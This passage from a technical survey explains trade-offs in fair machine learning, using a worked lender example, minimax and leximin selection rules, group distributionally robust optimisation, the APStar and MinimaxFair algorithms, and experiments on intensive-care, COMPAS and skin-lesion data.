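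A richer class of models can remove the trade-off even without the group label. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a single feature clusters around −μ in one group and around μ in the other. If μ is 5, nearly everyone in the first group has a value between −8 and −2, and nearly everyone in the second has one between 2 and 8. The correct answer is "yes" above −5 in the first group and below 5 in the second. A model with a single cut-off can be perfect for one group but is then wrong for about half of the other. A model that answers "yes" between −5 and 5 is almost perfect for both. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound for neural networks with one hidden layer, in which the part of the conflict due to limited capacity shrinks as the network grows, but the part due to overlapping groups with different outcome probabilities remains.

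A model that serves every group well may exist in the model class but be hard to find with ordinary training. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) considers groups for which different features are most useful. One classifier could in principle serve them all by relying on the features that cause the outcome. But training tends to favour simple patterns, so minimising average error leads towards the pattern that suits the majority. The paper proposes training several classifiers on different parts of the data. In such cases, a trade-off among trained models may reflect the training method more than any limit of the features or the model class.

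### Separate models and small groups

Training a separate model for each group avoids the trade-offs of sharing one model, but leaves each model with less data to learn from. Wang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, separate models never increase any group's loss. With limited data they can, and the risk is greater for the smaller group. The uncertainty in the paper's bounds grows roughly with √(D ÷ n), where D measures the flexibility of the model class and n is the size of the smaller group. The uncertainty is therefore about twice as large when the smaller group has 200 members as when it has 800.

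Training a separate model for each group has had mixed results. Dwork and colleagues tried it on 47 public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature in place of a protected attribute. Performance improved on many and fell on far fewer. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that separate classifiers raised the error rates of both groups, and they used a single model for the rest of their study.

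Dataset size seems to matter a good deal. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) found that fully separate training made little difference in most of the policy problems it examined. The exception was a housing-safety dataset about a tenth the size of the next smallest, where separate training considerably reduced precision (the share of selected cases that were correct) and reversed the original disparity. Dividing people by several attributes at once makes groups smaller still. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* warns that a classifier for every combination can easily overfit, learning accidents of its training sample. Its method lets an algorithm decide how to divide people, instead of using the demographic categories.

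Several methods fall between one shared model and fully separate ones. Dwork and colleagues train a model for each group on everyone's data, but multiply the loss on people outside the group by a number θ between 0 and 1. Setting θ to 0 gives a separate model, and setting it to 1 gives a pooled one. The best value depends on the size of the group and on Δ, a limit on how much the advantage of one model over another can differ between groups. Their error bound favours ignoring the other groups' data once a group has at least

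n = (2 ÷ Δ²) × ln(2 × number of models ÷ δ)

members, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. In the lender's class, Δ is 20 points, because M1 beats M4 by ten points in group A and loses to it by ten in group B. With five models and δ at 5%, the threshold is about 265 people. Group B has only 200, so the bound still favours giving some weight to group A's data, even though the groups disagree strongly about which model is better. A larger model class would raise the threshold.

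*Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (2024) fits a single regression for clinical prediction in which each feature can have a different effect in each group, with a separate complexity penalty for each group. Doctors can inspect the model, and it balances using information from the larger groups against allowing for differences between patients.

A designer can also keep the pooled model as a fallback. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, train a specialist model for each group and compare it with the pooled model on data held back from training. In the simplest version, each group gets whichever model did better for it. No group can then do worse on the held-back data than under the pooled model, but because of sampling error, the chosen model may be the worse one for new patients. In tests on three medical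 image datasets and two face datasets, the method improved fairness without making any group worse off.

### Adding data does not help every group

Chen and colleagues recommended collecting more data from the same population, but a hospital that has already used all its own records can only add data from elsewhere. Irene Chen returned to this problem in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), which used intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. The team trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group at the first hospital.

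At one hospital, adding data from any of the other hospitals raised overall accuracy and accuracy for White and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". Only 132 of that hospital's 2,456 patients were in this category, so a test set of 400 would contain about 21 of them, and one extra mistake would lower that group's accuracy by nearly five points. The pattern is a reason not to rely on overall accuracy, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

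Tan, Shen and Chen then tested some common rules for choosing which data to add. Increasing a group's share of the training data did not reliably improve accuracy for that group, and neither did adding more of its members. Choosing hospitals with similar patients did not work reliably either. The researchers measured similarity by how well a classifier could tell which of two hospitals a patient came from, and found no statistically significant link between similarity and the change in accuracy.

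The mean discrepancy was a better guide. It is the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will have an outcome and the share that does. If a model predicts death for 5% of a group and 15% die, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. Data that reduced this discrepancy for a minority group tended to raise the model's accuracy for that group. Part of that link is automatic, because the error rate cannot be lower than the discrepancy. Choosing data this way also requires known outcomes for enough members of the group, and these may be scarce.

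The researchers also tried calibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities to match observed frequencies. They concluded that choosing the right data mattered more, and that doing both generally worked best. The effect of calibration varied by group. With the best choice of added data, calibration increased the average gain in accuracy from 6.1 to 8.7 points for "Other" patients and from 2.3 to 2.8 for White patients, but reduced it from 4.2 to 3.4 for Black patients. With the worst choice, calibration turned a 3.4-point loss for White patients into a 1.2-point gain, but increased the loss from 3.4 to 13.0 points for "Other" patients and from 4.1 to 5.9 for Black patients.

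## Choosing the model with the lowest worst-group error

Better data can move the Pareto front, but the lender still has to choose one of the models on it. Unlike average-error training, which picks M1, the minimax rule takes no account of group size. It compares models only by the risk of whichever group each model serves worst. Martinez and colleagues apply it to the models on the front:

h* = the model h on the Pareto front with the lowest value of max_g R_g(h)

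The lender's Pareto front consists of M1, M2 and M3, whose worst-group error rates are 30%, 24% and 20%, so M3 is the minimax choice. In total, M3 makes 36 more errors per 1,000 applicants than M1.

The loss has to count both false positives and false negatives. A lender that applied the rule only to false positives, meaning loans to people who will default, could get a rate of zero in every group by refusing everyone. Diana and colleagues note this problem and suggest keeping every group's false positive rate under a ceiling while minimising overall error.

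### Why the front matters

M4 also has a worst-group error rate of 20%. If the lender applied the minimax rule to all five models, M3 and M4 would tie, even though M3 dominates M4. Restricting the choice to the front removes M4 without raising the worst-group error. The same holds for any finite class, because every dominated model is dominated by a model on the front, whose highest group risk is no greater.

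Diana and colleagues get the same protection another way, by minimising the highest group error over all models and then breaking ties by lowest overall error. M3 beats M4 on the tie-break, with 176 errors against 200. When everyone belongs to exactly one group, the chosen model is always on the Pareto front, because any model that dominated it would have a lower overall error and a highest group error no greater than its own, and so would have been chosen instead.

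### Group distributionally robust optimisation

A closely related method has no Pareto condition. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst case among a set of populations that it might face. In the group version, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied to large neural networks, the set contains every possible mixture of the groups. If a share q of future applicants belongs to group B, M3's error rate is

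17% × (1 − q) + 20% × q

The model's error on the mixture is highest, at 20%, when q is 1. Any model's error on a mixture is a weighted average of its group errors, so its worst mixture consists entirely of the group it serves worst. Preparing for the worst mixture therefore means choosing the model whose highest group error is lowest.

Minimax can be useful even when fairness is not the concern. As long as the groups themselves don't change, M3's overall error rate can't exceed 20% whatever the future mix of applicants, while M1's could reach 30%. Sagawa and colleagues wanted models that did not rely on misleading patterns. In one of their datasets, only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed waterbirds against a land background. A model can do well on average on such data by looking at the background instead of the bird, so they made each combination of bird type and background a group.

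M4 has the same 20% worst-group error as M3, so group distributionally robust optimisation can return either. Han and colleagues point out that the method guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. No other candidate model can have a lower risk for every group, because its highest group risk would then be lower too.

Convex group losses do not guarantee that every minimax model is Pareto optimal. Tanji and colleagues make the stronger claim that they do, and add that later researchers could therefore drop the explicit restriction to the front. A loss is convex if a model partway between two others never has a higher loss than the corresponding weighted average of theirs. Suppose the lender uses a mixed model, which picks at random, with fixed probabilities, which of several models to apply. If it applies M4 with probability t and M3 otherwise, its error rates are (17 + 3t)% for group A and 20%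 for group B, which are both linear in t and therefore convex. Every value of t gives a worst-group error of 20%, but any value above zero makes group A worse off without helping group B.

Han and colleagues prove that a minimax model must be Pareto optimal if the losses are strictly convex. Suppose h′ is better than h for group A and equal to it for group B. Under strict convexity, the model halfway between them has a loss strictly below the average of their losses for each group. It is therefore better than h for both groups, so h is not even weakly Pareto optimal and cannot be minimax. Error rates are not strictly convex, so a lender that counts mistakes still needs the Pareto front or a tie-break to make sure its minimax model is Pareto optimal.

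Preparing for every possible mixture may also be too cautious. Tanji and colleagues report that minimax is often criticized for giving too much weight to a single group, and they describe versions that consider a smaller set of mixtures. If the lender is sure that group B will never make up more than half of its applicants, the worst case for each model is an even split. At that split, M2's error rate is 18%, compared with 18.5% for M3 and 20% for M1, so the lender would choose M2.

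### Ties on the front and leximin

Two models on the Pareto front can still tie under the minimax rule. Suppose two models have error rates of (20%, 8%, 15%) and (20%, 13%, 13%) in three groups. Neither dominates the other, since the first is better for the second group and worse for the third. They tie because both have a worst-group error of 20%.

If the groups are the same size, the first model has the lower average error, about 14.3% against 15.3%, so the tie-break on overall error picks it. Leximin extends the minimax rule by comparing the second-highest group errors, then the third-highest if those are equal, and so on. It picks the second model, whose second-highest error is 13% against the first model's 15%. The tie-break on overall error would also pick the second model if the third group were more than two and a half times as large as the second, but leximin's choice doesn't depend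 on group sizes.

The economist Amartya Sen introduced leximin to the theory of social choice in 1970. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, applied it to group errors in machine learning, with this definition:

- γ₁ is the lowest value that any model achieves for its highest group error, and H₁ is the set of models that achieve it.
- γ₂ is the lowest value that any model in H₁ achieves for its second-highest group error, and H₂ is the set of models in H₁ that achieve it.
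- The process continues until it has covered every group.

The second-worst group can differ between models. In the example above, it is the third group under the first model, while the second and third groups tie under the other model.

Leximin can be applied to all the models without first restricting them to the Pareto front. If one model dominates another, its errors, sorted from highest to lowest, are no higher at any position and lower in at least one, so leximin ranks it above the other. Among the lender's five models, M3 and M4 tie for the lowest worst-group error at 20%, and leximin selects M3 because its other error is 17%, compared with 20% for M4.

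A weakness of leximin is that a tiny mistake in the first step can change the later ones completely. Diana and colleagues give an example with three groups and two models, which the designer may also mix. With a small margin of 0.2 points, the models have these error rates:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Second model | 50.2% | 0% | 50% |
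| Even mix of the two | 50.1% | 25% | 25% |

The exact answer is the first model, because any use of the second raises group 1's error above 50%. But if the designer overestimates the lowest achievable worst-group error by a tenth of a percentage point, at 50.1% instead of 50%, the even mix also qualifies, and it has the lowest second-highest error. Choosing the mix instead of the first model halves group 2's error rate and raises group 3's from zero to 25%.

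Designers always work with estimates, so Diana and colleagues developed an approximate definition that allows for this instability. They also restated the exact definition using limits on the total error of every pair of groups, every set of three, and so on, which makes the problem easier to solve by computer.

### Models with equal risks

A Pareto optimal model with the same risk in every group is always a minimax choice. Martinez and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose a Pareto optimal model h has risk r in every group. If another model h′ had a lower worst-group risk, its risk would be below r in every group, so h could not be Pareto optimal.

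The proof needs only weak Pareto optimality, which is why M4, with 20% error in both groups, ties for the lowest worst-group error among the five models. If h is fully Pareto optimal, no model with a different list of risks can tie with it. Such a model with the same worst-group risk would have no group above r and at least one below it, so it would dominate h.

A model on the Pareto front with equal group risks is always minimax, but a minimax model need not have equal risks. M3's error rates are 17% and 20%, yet it is the minimax choice because no model in the class gets group B's error below 20%.

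### When minimax and the smallest gap agree

A designer might instead choose the model on the Pareto front with the smallest gap in error between groups. Martinez and colleagues say that this gives the same result as minimax when there are two groups. This is true if the front is connected, meaning that it has no jumps.

When there are two groups, the model on the Pareto front with the smallest gap between the groups' risks also has the lowest worst-group risk. Suppose the designer starts at the model that is best for group A and moves along the front towards the one that is best for group B. Group A's risk rises and group B's falls. If the two risks meet, the gap is zero at that point, and by the equal-risk result the model there is also minimax. If group B's risk stays higher all the way, the worst-group risk and the gap are both smallest at the model that is best for group B. If group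 A's risk is higher all the way, both are smallest at the model that is best for group A.

Whether the two groups' risks are equal under the minimax model depends on the inputs. Liang and colleagues call inputs group-balanced if each group has the lower error under its own best model, and group-skewed otherwise. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) describes the skewed case using a graph with one group's error on each axis, where both groups' best points lie on the same side of the line of equal errors. The minimax model is then at one end of the front. In the lender's case, group B has the higher error rate under both M1 and M3, so minimax selects M3, the end that is best for group B.

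With a short list of models, the front has jumps, and the minimax and smallest-gap rules can select different models. Suppose there are only two models. The first has error rates of 10% for group A and 20% for group B, and the second has 21% and 18%. Both are on the front. Minimax selects the first, because its worst-group error is 20% instead of 21%, while the smallest-gap rule selects the second, because its gap is 3 points instead of 10. Choosing the second model lowers group B's error rate by 2 points but raises group A's by 11, to a higher rate than either group has under the first model.

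Mixed models remove this conflict by adding points on the Pareto front between the original models. Applying the second model with probability 10/13 and the first with probability 3/13 gives both groups an error rate of about 18.5%. This mixed model has no gap between the groups and a lower worst-group error than either original model, so both rules choose it.

With three groups, filling in the front does not help. Compare these two models, taking the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest group errors:

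| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Worst-group error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10 |
| Second model | 19% | 21% | 15% | 21% | 6 |

Minimax picks the first model and the smallest-gap rule picks the second. The second model raises both the lowest and the highest error, but it is still on the Pareto front because it is better for group 3. If the lender can also mix the models, using the second five times in seven gives the smallest gap, about 4.3 points. Minimax still picks the first model alone, because any use of the second raises group 2's error above 20%. Martinez and colleagues give this kind of case as a reason to minimise the highest risk instead of the gap.

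### The list of groups can change the answer

Both rules apply only to the groups on the designer's list. Suppose again that half of group A is younger and half older, with these error rates in the two halves:

| Model | A, younger | A, older | B | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 5% | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| M2 | 6% | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| M3 | 8% | 26% | 20% | 26% |
| M4 | 12% | 28% | 20% | 28% |
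| M5 | 16% | 14% | 26% | 26% |

Group A's overall rates are the same as before, but the minimax choice changes from M3 to M2. Under M3, older members of group A have a higher error rate than group B. This was not visible in group A's average because M3 is wrong for only 8% of the younger members.

Splitting a group can raise a model's worst-group error but never lower it, because the group's error rate is an average of its parts' rates. If the lender kept splitting until each applicant was a separate group, any model that made at least one mistake would have a worst-group error of 100%, and the minimax rule could no longer distinguish between imperfect models.

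Groups may also overlap, as women, older people and older women do. If the list contains every combination of the attributes, adding the broader groups does not change the minimax value. For example, if the error rates for older women and younger women are each at most 20%, the rate for all women is also at most 20%, because it is a weighted average of the two. This may not hold for parity criteria. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) warns that a model can meet a fairness criterion for small subgroups and still fail it for the broader groups.

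Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 subgroups, more than the lender has applicants. *Doubly-Regressing Approach* notes that some subgroups then have too little data to estimate well how the model treats them.

### Protecting groups without labels

A lender that has no group labels, or that overlooks a group in need of protection, can still limit the risk of every group above a minimum size. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) used distributionally robust optimisation to put an upper bound on the risk of unlabelled minority groups. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) gives a simple form of the bound. If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the average loss among the share α of people with the largest losses.

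*Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* (Martinez, Bertran and colleagues, 2021) combined this idea with Pareto optimality. The designer chooses a minimum group share, ρ, and the method looks for the model with the lowest risk in the worst possible group of at least that size. Groups can be defined by people's features, their outcomes or both.

Two groups are enough for this, even though there are an enormous number of ways to divide the population. For any model, the worst possible group consists of the share ρ of people with the largest losses, because replacing any of them with someone outside the group could not raise the average loss. Everyone else can go in the second group. Martinez and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable worst-group risk is the same with more groups, provided there are few enough for each to contain at least a share ρ of the population.

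If the lender sets ρ at 20%, the worst possible group contains 200 applicants. M1 makes 140 errors, so its worst group contains those 140 applicants and 60 whom it judged correctly, an error rate of 70%. For M3, with 176 errors, the rate is 88%. The lender would therefore choose M1, whereas minimax over groups A and B favours M3. When models give fixed yes-or-no answers and the loss only counts errors, blind protection favours the model with the fewest total errors, just as average-error training does. The two rules differ only when some mistakes count more than others, as they do under Brier loss and cross-entropy, which penalise confident mistakes more heavily.

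Without the Pareto condition, a method that minimizes only the largest losses can leave people outside the high-loss group with higher losses than necessary. Blind Pareto Fairness therefore gives every person at least a small weight in training. For strictly convex, bounded losses, this guarantees that the chosen model is Pareto optimal for the high-loss group and everyone else.

Blind Pareto Fairness can be much more accurate than distributionally robust optimisation when ρ is small. On the census income data, with ρ at 15%, its accuracy was 62.3% for white people and 67.5% for Black people, compared with 55.5% and 57.0% for distributionally robust optimisation. With ρ at 40%, both methods had an accuracy of 80.2% for white people and 88.0% for Black people. On data about reoffending and intensive care, Martinez and colleagues found no major difference between the methods for the demographic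 groups they checked.

These figures also show how much accuracy the designer gives up to protect very small groups. Below a critical size, the only minimax model is one that gives every outcome the same probability for everyone, which is no better than guessing at random. For Brier loss and cross-entropy, this size is

ρ* = (number of possible outcomes) × (average probability of the least likely outcome, given a person's features)

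Suppose 90 of 100 applicants with the same features repay and 10 default. One possible group contains the 10 who default and 10 of those who repay. Their features match those of the other 80, so the model gives all 100 the same prediction. If it predicts a 90% chance of repayment, its Brier loss is 1.62 for each defaulter and 0.02 for each person who repays, an average of 0.82 in this group. A prediction of 50% gives a loss of 0.5 for everyone, the lowest average possible for this group. If every set of features had the same 90–10 split, the critical size would be 20% of the population.

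With two possible outcomes, the critical size is twice the error rate of the best possible predictor. If no predictor could improve on M1's 14% error, the critical size would be 28%. Group B is only 20% of applicants, so a lender that tried to protect every possible group that small would end up predicting 50% for everyone. On the census income data, the critical size was about 30%.

Protecting unknown groups, or blind protection, may give the worst known group a much higher risk than a minimax model trained for the known groups would. Martinez and colleagues prove that this increase is at most the worst-group risk that blind protection achieves minus the lowest possible average risk. The increase is zero if one of the known groups is the worst possible group.

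The people with the largest losses may not belong to a disadvantaged group. With ρ at 15% on the census income data, the high-risk group was 89% white and 5.6% Black, while the whole dataset was 86% white and 9.6% Black. About half of the high-risk group were high earners, compared with 24% of the dataset. Some large losses may also come from faulty records. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* warns that outliers can look like a minority group, so a method designed to protect unknown minorities may give extra weight to bad data.

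## How minimax models are computed and how they performed

The lender can find the minimax model by comparing five rows of a table. A designer choosing among all linear classifiers can't list the options and has to find a good one by training. Standard training methods minimise a single number, so the usual approach is to combine the group risks into a weighted sum, train a model to minimise it, find the group with the highest risk, and train again with more weight on that group.

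### Weighted sums of group risks

With group weights w_A and w_B, the training objective is

w_A × R_A(h) + w_B × R_B(h)

Average-error training is the special case in which each group's weight is its share of the population. Only the ratio of the weights affects which model is chosen, because doubling both weights doubles the sum for every model.

Moving from M1 to M2 raises group A's error by two points and lowers group B's by six, so it reduces the weighted sum if A's weight is less than three times B's. Moving from M2 to M3 raises group A's error by five points and lowers group B's by four, so it reduces the weighted sum only if A's weight is less than 0.8 times B's.

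| A's weight ÷ B's weight | Model with the lowest sum |
|---|---|
| Above 3 | M1 |
| Between 0.8 and 3 | M2 |
| Below 0.8 | M3 |

Weighting the groups by population share gives a ratio of 4 and selects M1, while equal weights give a ratio of 1 and select M2. Equal weighting, often called balanced training, is a common remedy for small groups, and a designer can also achieve it by sampling each group equally often. Here it cuts group B's error rate from 30% to 24% but does not select the minimax model, M3, which is selected only if group B gets more than five-ninths of the total weight.

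If every weight is positive, the model with the lowest sum is always Pareto optimal, because a model that dominated it would have a lower sum. M4 and M5 therefore never appear in the table. If a weight is zero, a model with the lowest sum may not be Pareto optimal. For example, if group A's weight is zero, the sum counts only group B's errors, and M3 ties with M4.

Yet some models on the front can be reached only with a zero weight. For the earlier applicants, who repay 90% of the time in group A and 30% in group B, the best shared prediction under Brier loss is a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.3. Predicting 0.9 is Pareto optimal because any other prediction is worse for group A, but any positive weight on group B pulls the prediction below 0.9. This can matter for the minimax rule, which selects an end of the front whenever one group has the higher risk even under its own best model.

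### Models that no weights can find

Suppose the lender adds a sixth model, M6, with error rates of 16.5% for group A and 23% for group B. No single model dominates it, because M1, M2 and M5 are worse for group B, and M3 and M4 are worse for group A. But M6 has a lower weighted sum of error rates than M2 only if the ratio of A's weight to B's is below about 0.22, and a lower sum than M3 only if the ratio is above 6. No ratio satisfies both conditions, so training on a weighted sum will never produce M6.

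The lender loses little by missing M6 if it can use mixed models. Randomly applying M2 to half the applicants and M3 to the other half gives the two groups error rates of 14.5% and 22%, both lower than under M6, so M6 is no longer on the Pareto front once the class includes mixed models.

Minimizing a weighted sum of group errors can also fail to find the minimax model. Suppose a class contains three models, with error rates of (10%, 30%), (30%, 10%) and (21%, 21%). The third has the lowest worst-group error, but no choice of weights gives it the lowest weighted sum. With equal weights, its sum is 42, against 40 for each of the others. A designer who has to use a single model would need another method to find it. If randomizing is allowed, picking between the first two models with equal probability gives both groups an expected error of 20%, which is lower than the third model's 21%.

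Martinez and colleagues give two conditions under which weighting the group risks can produce every model on the Pareto front. The group risks must be convex, and so must the model class, meaning that it contains every model formed by averaging the predictions of two of its members in a fixed proportion. The theorem requires positive weights, so it technically needs an exception for end points like the prediction of 0.9.

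Brier loss and cross-entropy are convex in a model's predictions. Martinez and colleagues argue that neural networks form a convex class because a large enough network can approximate almost any function, including the average of two other networks. Training may still fail to find the best network, since the loss is usually far from convex in the network's parameters. Logistic regression models, which convert a weighted sum of features into a probability, do not form a convex class, because the average of two such models is generally not another one.

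### APStar

The best weights depend on error rates that the designer doesn't know until the models have been trained. Martinez and colleagues search for them with an algorithm called APStar, short for Approximate Projection onto Star Sets:

1. Train a model with some starting weights, and take its highest group risk as the target to beat.
2. Mark every group whose risk under the latest model is at least as high as the target.
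3. Shift some weight to the marked groups, dividing it equally among them.
4. Train a new model. If its highest group risk is below the target, save the model and lower the target to match.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the search stops making progress.

In the experiments, the update in step 3 was

new weights = K/(K + 1) × old weights + 1/(K + 1) × (equal weights on the marked groups)

K starts at 1 and rises by one each round, so the steps get smaller. After an improvement, K drops back to a preset value if it is above that value.

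Suppose the lender starts with equal weights. The first model is M2, so the target is 24%, and only group B is marked. With K = 1, the new weights are halfway between (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), or 0.25 for group A and 0.75 for group B. The ratio of A's weight to B's is one-third, so the next model is M3, and the target falls to 20%. Later rounds shift more weight to group B, but no model does better than M3.

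The search works because shifting weight to a single group never raises that group's risk. But with three or more groups, lowering one group's risk can push another's above the target, so the algorithm must find weights that bring every group's risk below the target at once.

Step 4 can take a lot of computation because it trains a whole model each round. Martinez and colleagues allowed at most 20 rounds. They also tried a version that needs less computation per round. It estimates each group's outcome probabilities once, then uses the earlier formula for a shared prediction to recalculate the shared predictor for each new set of weights. This version could run for 500 rounds, but it needs a separate model for each group and did no better on the intensive-care data.

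APStar has no proof of convergence. It always succeeded in simulations with three groups and was faster than random search, but Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that it might cycle in unusual cases. It also returns only one model. In the three-model example above, it would return one of the first two, with a worst-group error of 30%.

### MinimaxFair

Diana and colleagues avoid both limitations by treating the problem as a repeated game. One player, the learner, picks a model. The other, the regulator, sets the group weights and tries to make the weighted error as high as possible. Their algorithm, MinimaxFair, works as follows:

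1. Set each group's weight to its share of the population.
2. Train the model with the lowest weighted sum of group errors.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × its error under that model), where η is the step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Return a mixed model that picks one of the rounds at random, with equal probability, and applies the model from that round.

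In the first round, the lender weights group A at 0.8 and group B at 0.2, and selects M1. With a step size of 5, group A's error of 10% multiplies its weight by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and group B's error of 30% multiplies its weight by e^1.5, or about 4.48. The ratio of A's weight to B's falls from 4 to 1.47, so the lender selects M2 in the next round.

| Round | A's weight ÷ B's weight | Model | Error rate, A | Error rate, B |
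|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | M1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.47 | M2 | 12% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.81 | M2 | 12% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.44 | M3 | 17% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.38 | M3 | 17% | 20% |

In round 3, the ratio is still just above 0.8, and it must fall below that for M3 to be selected, so the algorithm selects M2 again. From round 4 on, the algorithm always selects M3. Group B has the higher error rate even under M3, so its relative weight keeps growing.

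The mixed model includes the models from the early rounds. After 10 rounds, it applies M1 to a tenth of applicants, M2 to a fifth and M3 to the rest, for error rates of 15.3% and 21.8%. After 100 rounds, the rates are 16.8% and 20.2%. The lender would do better to discard the early models and use M3 alone.

Keeping only the last model is not safe in general. Suppose two models have error rates of (10%, 30%) and (30%, 10%) on two groups. The algorithm keeps switching between them, so whichever model comes last is wrong 30% of the time for one group. A mix of the models from many rounds has an error rate close to 20% for both groups.

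#### Why it converges

Diana and colleagues prove that the mixed model's worst-group error is within ε of the lowest possible after

T = ln(number of groups) ÷ (2ε²)

rounds. The argument combines two facts. First, no choice of weights can push the learner's weighted error above the minimax value. The minimax model's error is at or below that value for every group, and the learner picks a model whose weighted error is at least as low. Second, the regulator's update rule guarantees that the weighted error, averaged over all rounds, is at most ε below what the regulator would have got by putting all the weight on the single worst group throughout. Together, these facts mean that the worst group's average error is at most ε above the minimax value.

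For two groups and a margin of one percentage point, the formula gives about 3,466 rounds. This number grows slowly as groups are added, so 1,024 groups would need only ten times as many. The formula comes from a standard result that assumes equal starting weights. Starting from population shares can require more rounds if a group is small. For the lender, about 8,050 would be enough.

The guarantee also requires a step size much smaller than 5. With a step size of 0.04, which suits the 3,466-round calculation, MinimaxFair would spend 312 rounds on M1 and M2 before reaching M3. After 3,466 rounds, group B's error rate under the mixed model would be about 20.4%.

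The proof assumes that step 2 finds the model with the lowest weighted sum. This is realistic for linear regression with squared error, which a computer can solve exactly. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is much harder, so designers usually train on a convex substitute such as cross-entropy. The guarantee then covers the substitute loss, and the error rates may behave differently. On data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, Diana and colleagues found that the trade-off between overall and worst-group performance had a similar shape whether they measured the substitute loss or the error rate.

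#### Using a mixed model

The guarantee covers each group's expected error over the random choice of model. Because the model is chosen at random, two applicants with identical records may get different decisions, which a lender might find hard to justify to the one it refused. When predictions can be averaged, as with house prices or probabilities, the designer can use the average of the models' predictions instead of choosing a model at random. If the loss is convex, this does not raise any group's risk.

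Choosing a model at random causes another complication when people change their behaviour to get a better decision. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) extends minimax training to applicants who can alter their recorded features with some effort, which may differ between groups. If applicants know only the probability that a lender will choose each model, the group errors need not be simple averages of the errors under each model, and the optimisation problem is no longer convex. The paper therefore has the lender draw one model at random and reveal it before applicants respond.

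Retraining from scratch each round is also wasteful for some kinds of model. Gradient boosting, a leading method for data in tables, builds a model from a sequence of small decision trees. *M²FGB* (2025) runs the minimax search as the model is built, updating the group weights before adding each tree.

### Allowing a higher worst-group error

A designer may not want the exact minimax model if accepting a slightly higher worst-group error would avoid many errors overall. The relaxed version of MinimaxFair looks for the mixed model with the lowest overall error that keeps every group's error at or below a given ceiling γ.

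Each group's total weight is its population share plus an extra weight, λ, which starts at zero. After each round, the algorithm adds η × (the group's error − γ) to λ, but never lets λ go below zero. A group whose error is above the ceiling, γ, therefore gains weight, and a group whose error is below it loses some or all of any extra weight it has.

If the lender sets the ceiling at 22%, M2 exceeds it and M3's error rate is lower than necessary. The best solution is an equal mix of the two, with error rates of 14.5% and 22%. It makes an expected 160 errors per 1,000 applicants, compared with 176 for M3. The extra weight on group B settles around 0.8, making the ratio of the weights exactly 0.8, the point at which M2 and M3 tie. Raising the ceiling to 24% would let the lender use M2 alone, with 144 errors per 1,000.

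The method needs only a small change to handle overlapping groups. Each person's loss gets an extra weight for every group they belong to, so an error about an older woman counts towards the totals for both women and older people.

The convergence bound for the relaxed version is far weaker:

T = (1/ε² + 2 × number of groups)² ÷ (4ε²)

With two groups and a margin of one percentage point, the bound is about 250 billion rounds. It proves that the method eventually converges, but designers can't use it to decide how many rounds to run.

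The relaxed version also works for false positives, where the exact minimax rule would favour a negative prediction for everyone. Diana and colleagues tested this on the COMPAS data, predicting whether 4,904 people arrested in a Florida county would reoffend. A false positive here is someone wrongly predicted to reoffend. The model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst-served group. Capping that rate at 5% raised the overall error to 39%. Capping it at zero raised the overall error to 44% and left a model that could not identify anyone as likely to reoffend.

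### The first experiments

Early experiments, published in 2020 and 2021, showed that the algorithms could lower worst-group error on real data. The size of the reduction depended heavily on how the researchers defined the groups.

#### Deaths in intensive care

In the intensive-care experiment described earlier, Martinez and colleagues used notes from the public MIMIC-III database, covering each patient's first 48 hours. They defined the eight groups partly by whether the patient died.

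| Training | Overall accuracy | Average of the group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-error | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% |
| Balanced | 79.4% | 77.5% | 66.8% |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% |

Minimax training raised worst-group accuracy by 53.6 points, but balanced training alone raised it by 47.8. The remaining 5.8 points came with a further 3.2-point drop in overall accuracy.

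About 88.6% of the patients survived, so a model that always predicted survival would be right nearly as often as the one trained to minimize average error. The minimax model was wrong more often than this trivial model, but it identified far more of the patients who would die.

Three earlier fairness methods reached only 25.1% to 32.0% in the worst group. The comparison favours minimax training because Martinez and colleagues gave at least two of these methods only age and ethnicity as protected attributes. Those two methods were not designed to treat patients who died as a protected group.

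#### Skin lesions

The second medical experiment used a dataset of over 10,000 images of seven types of skin lesion. Martinez and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy by age or race under ordinary training, so they used the seven diagnoses as the groups for the minimax rule. The table shows accuracy for three of the diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Share of images | Average-error training | Balanced training | Minimax training |
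|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common moles | 67% | 93.7% | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Melanoma | 11.1% | 43.7% | 58.1% | 67.5% |
| Dermatofibroma, a benign growth | 1.1% | 2.6% | 75.7% | 69.6% |

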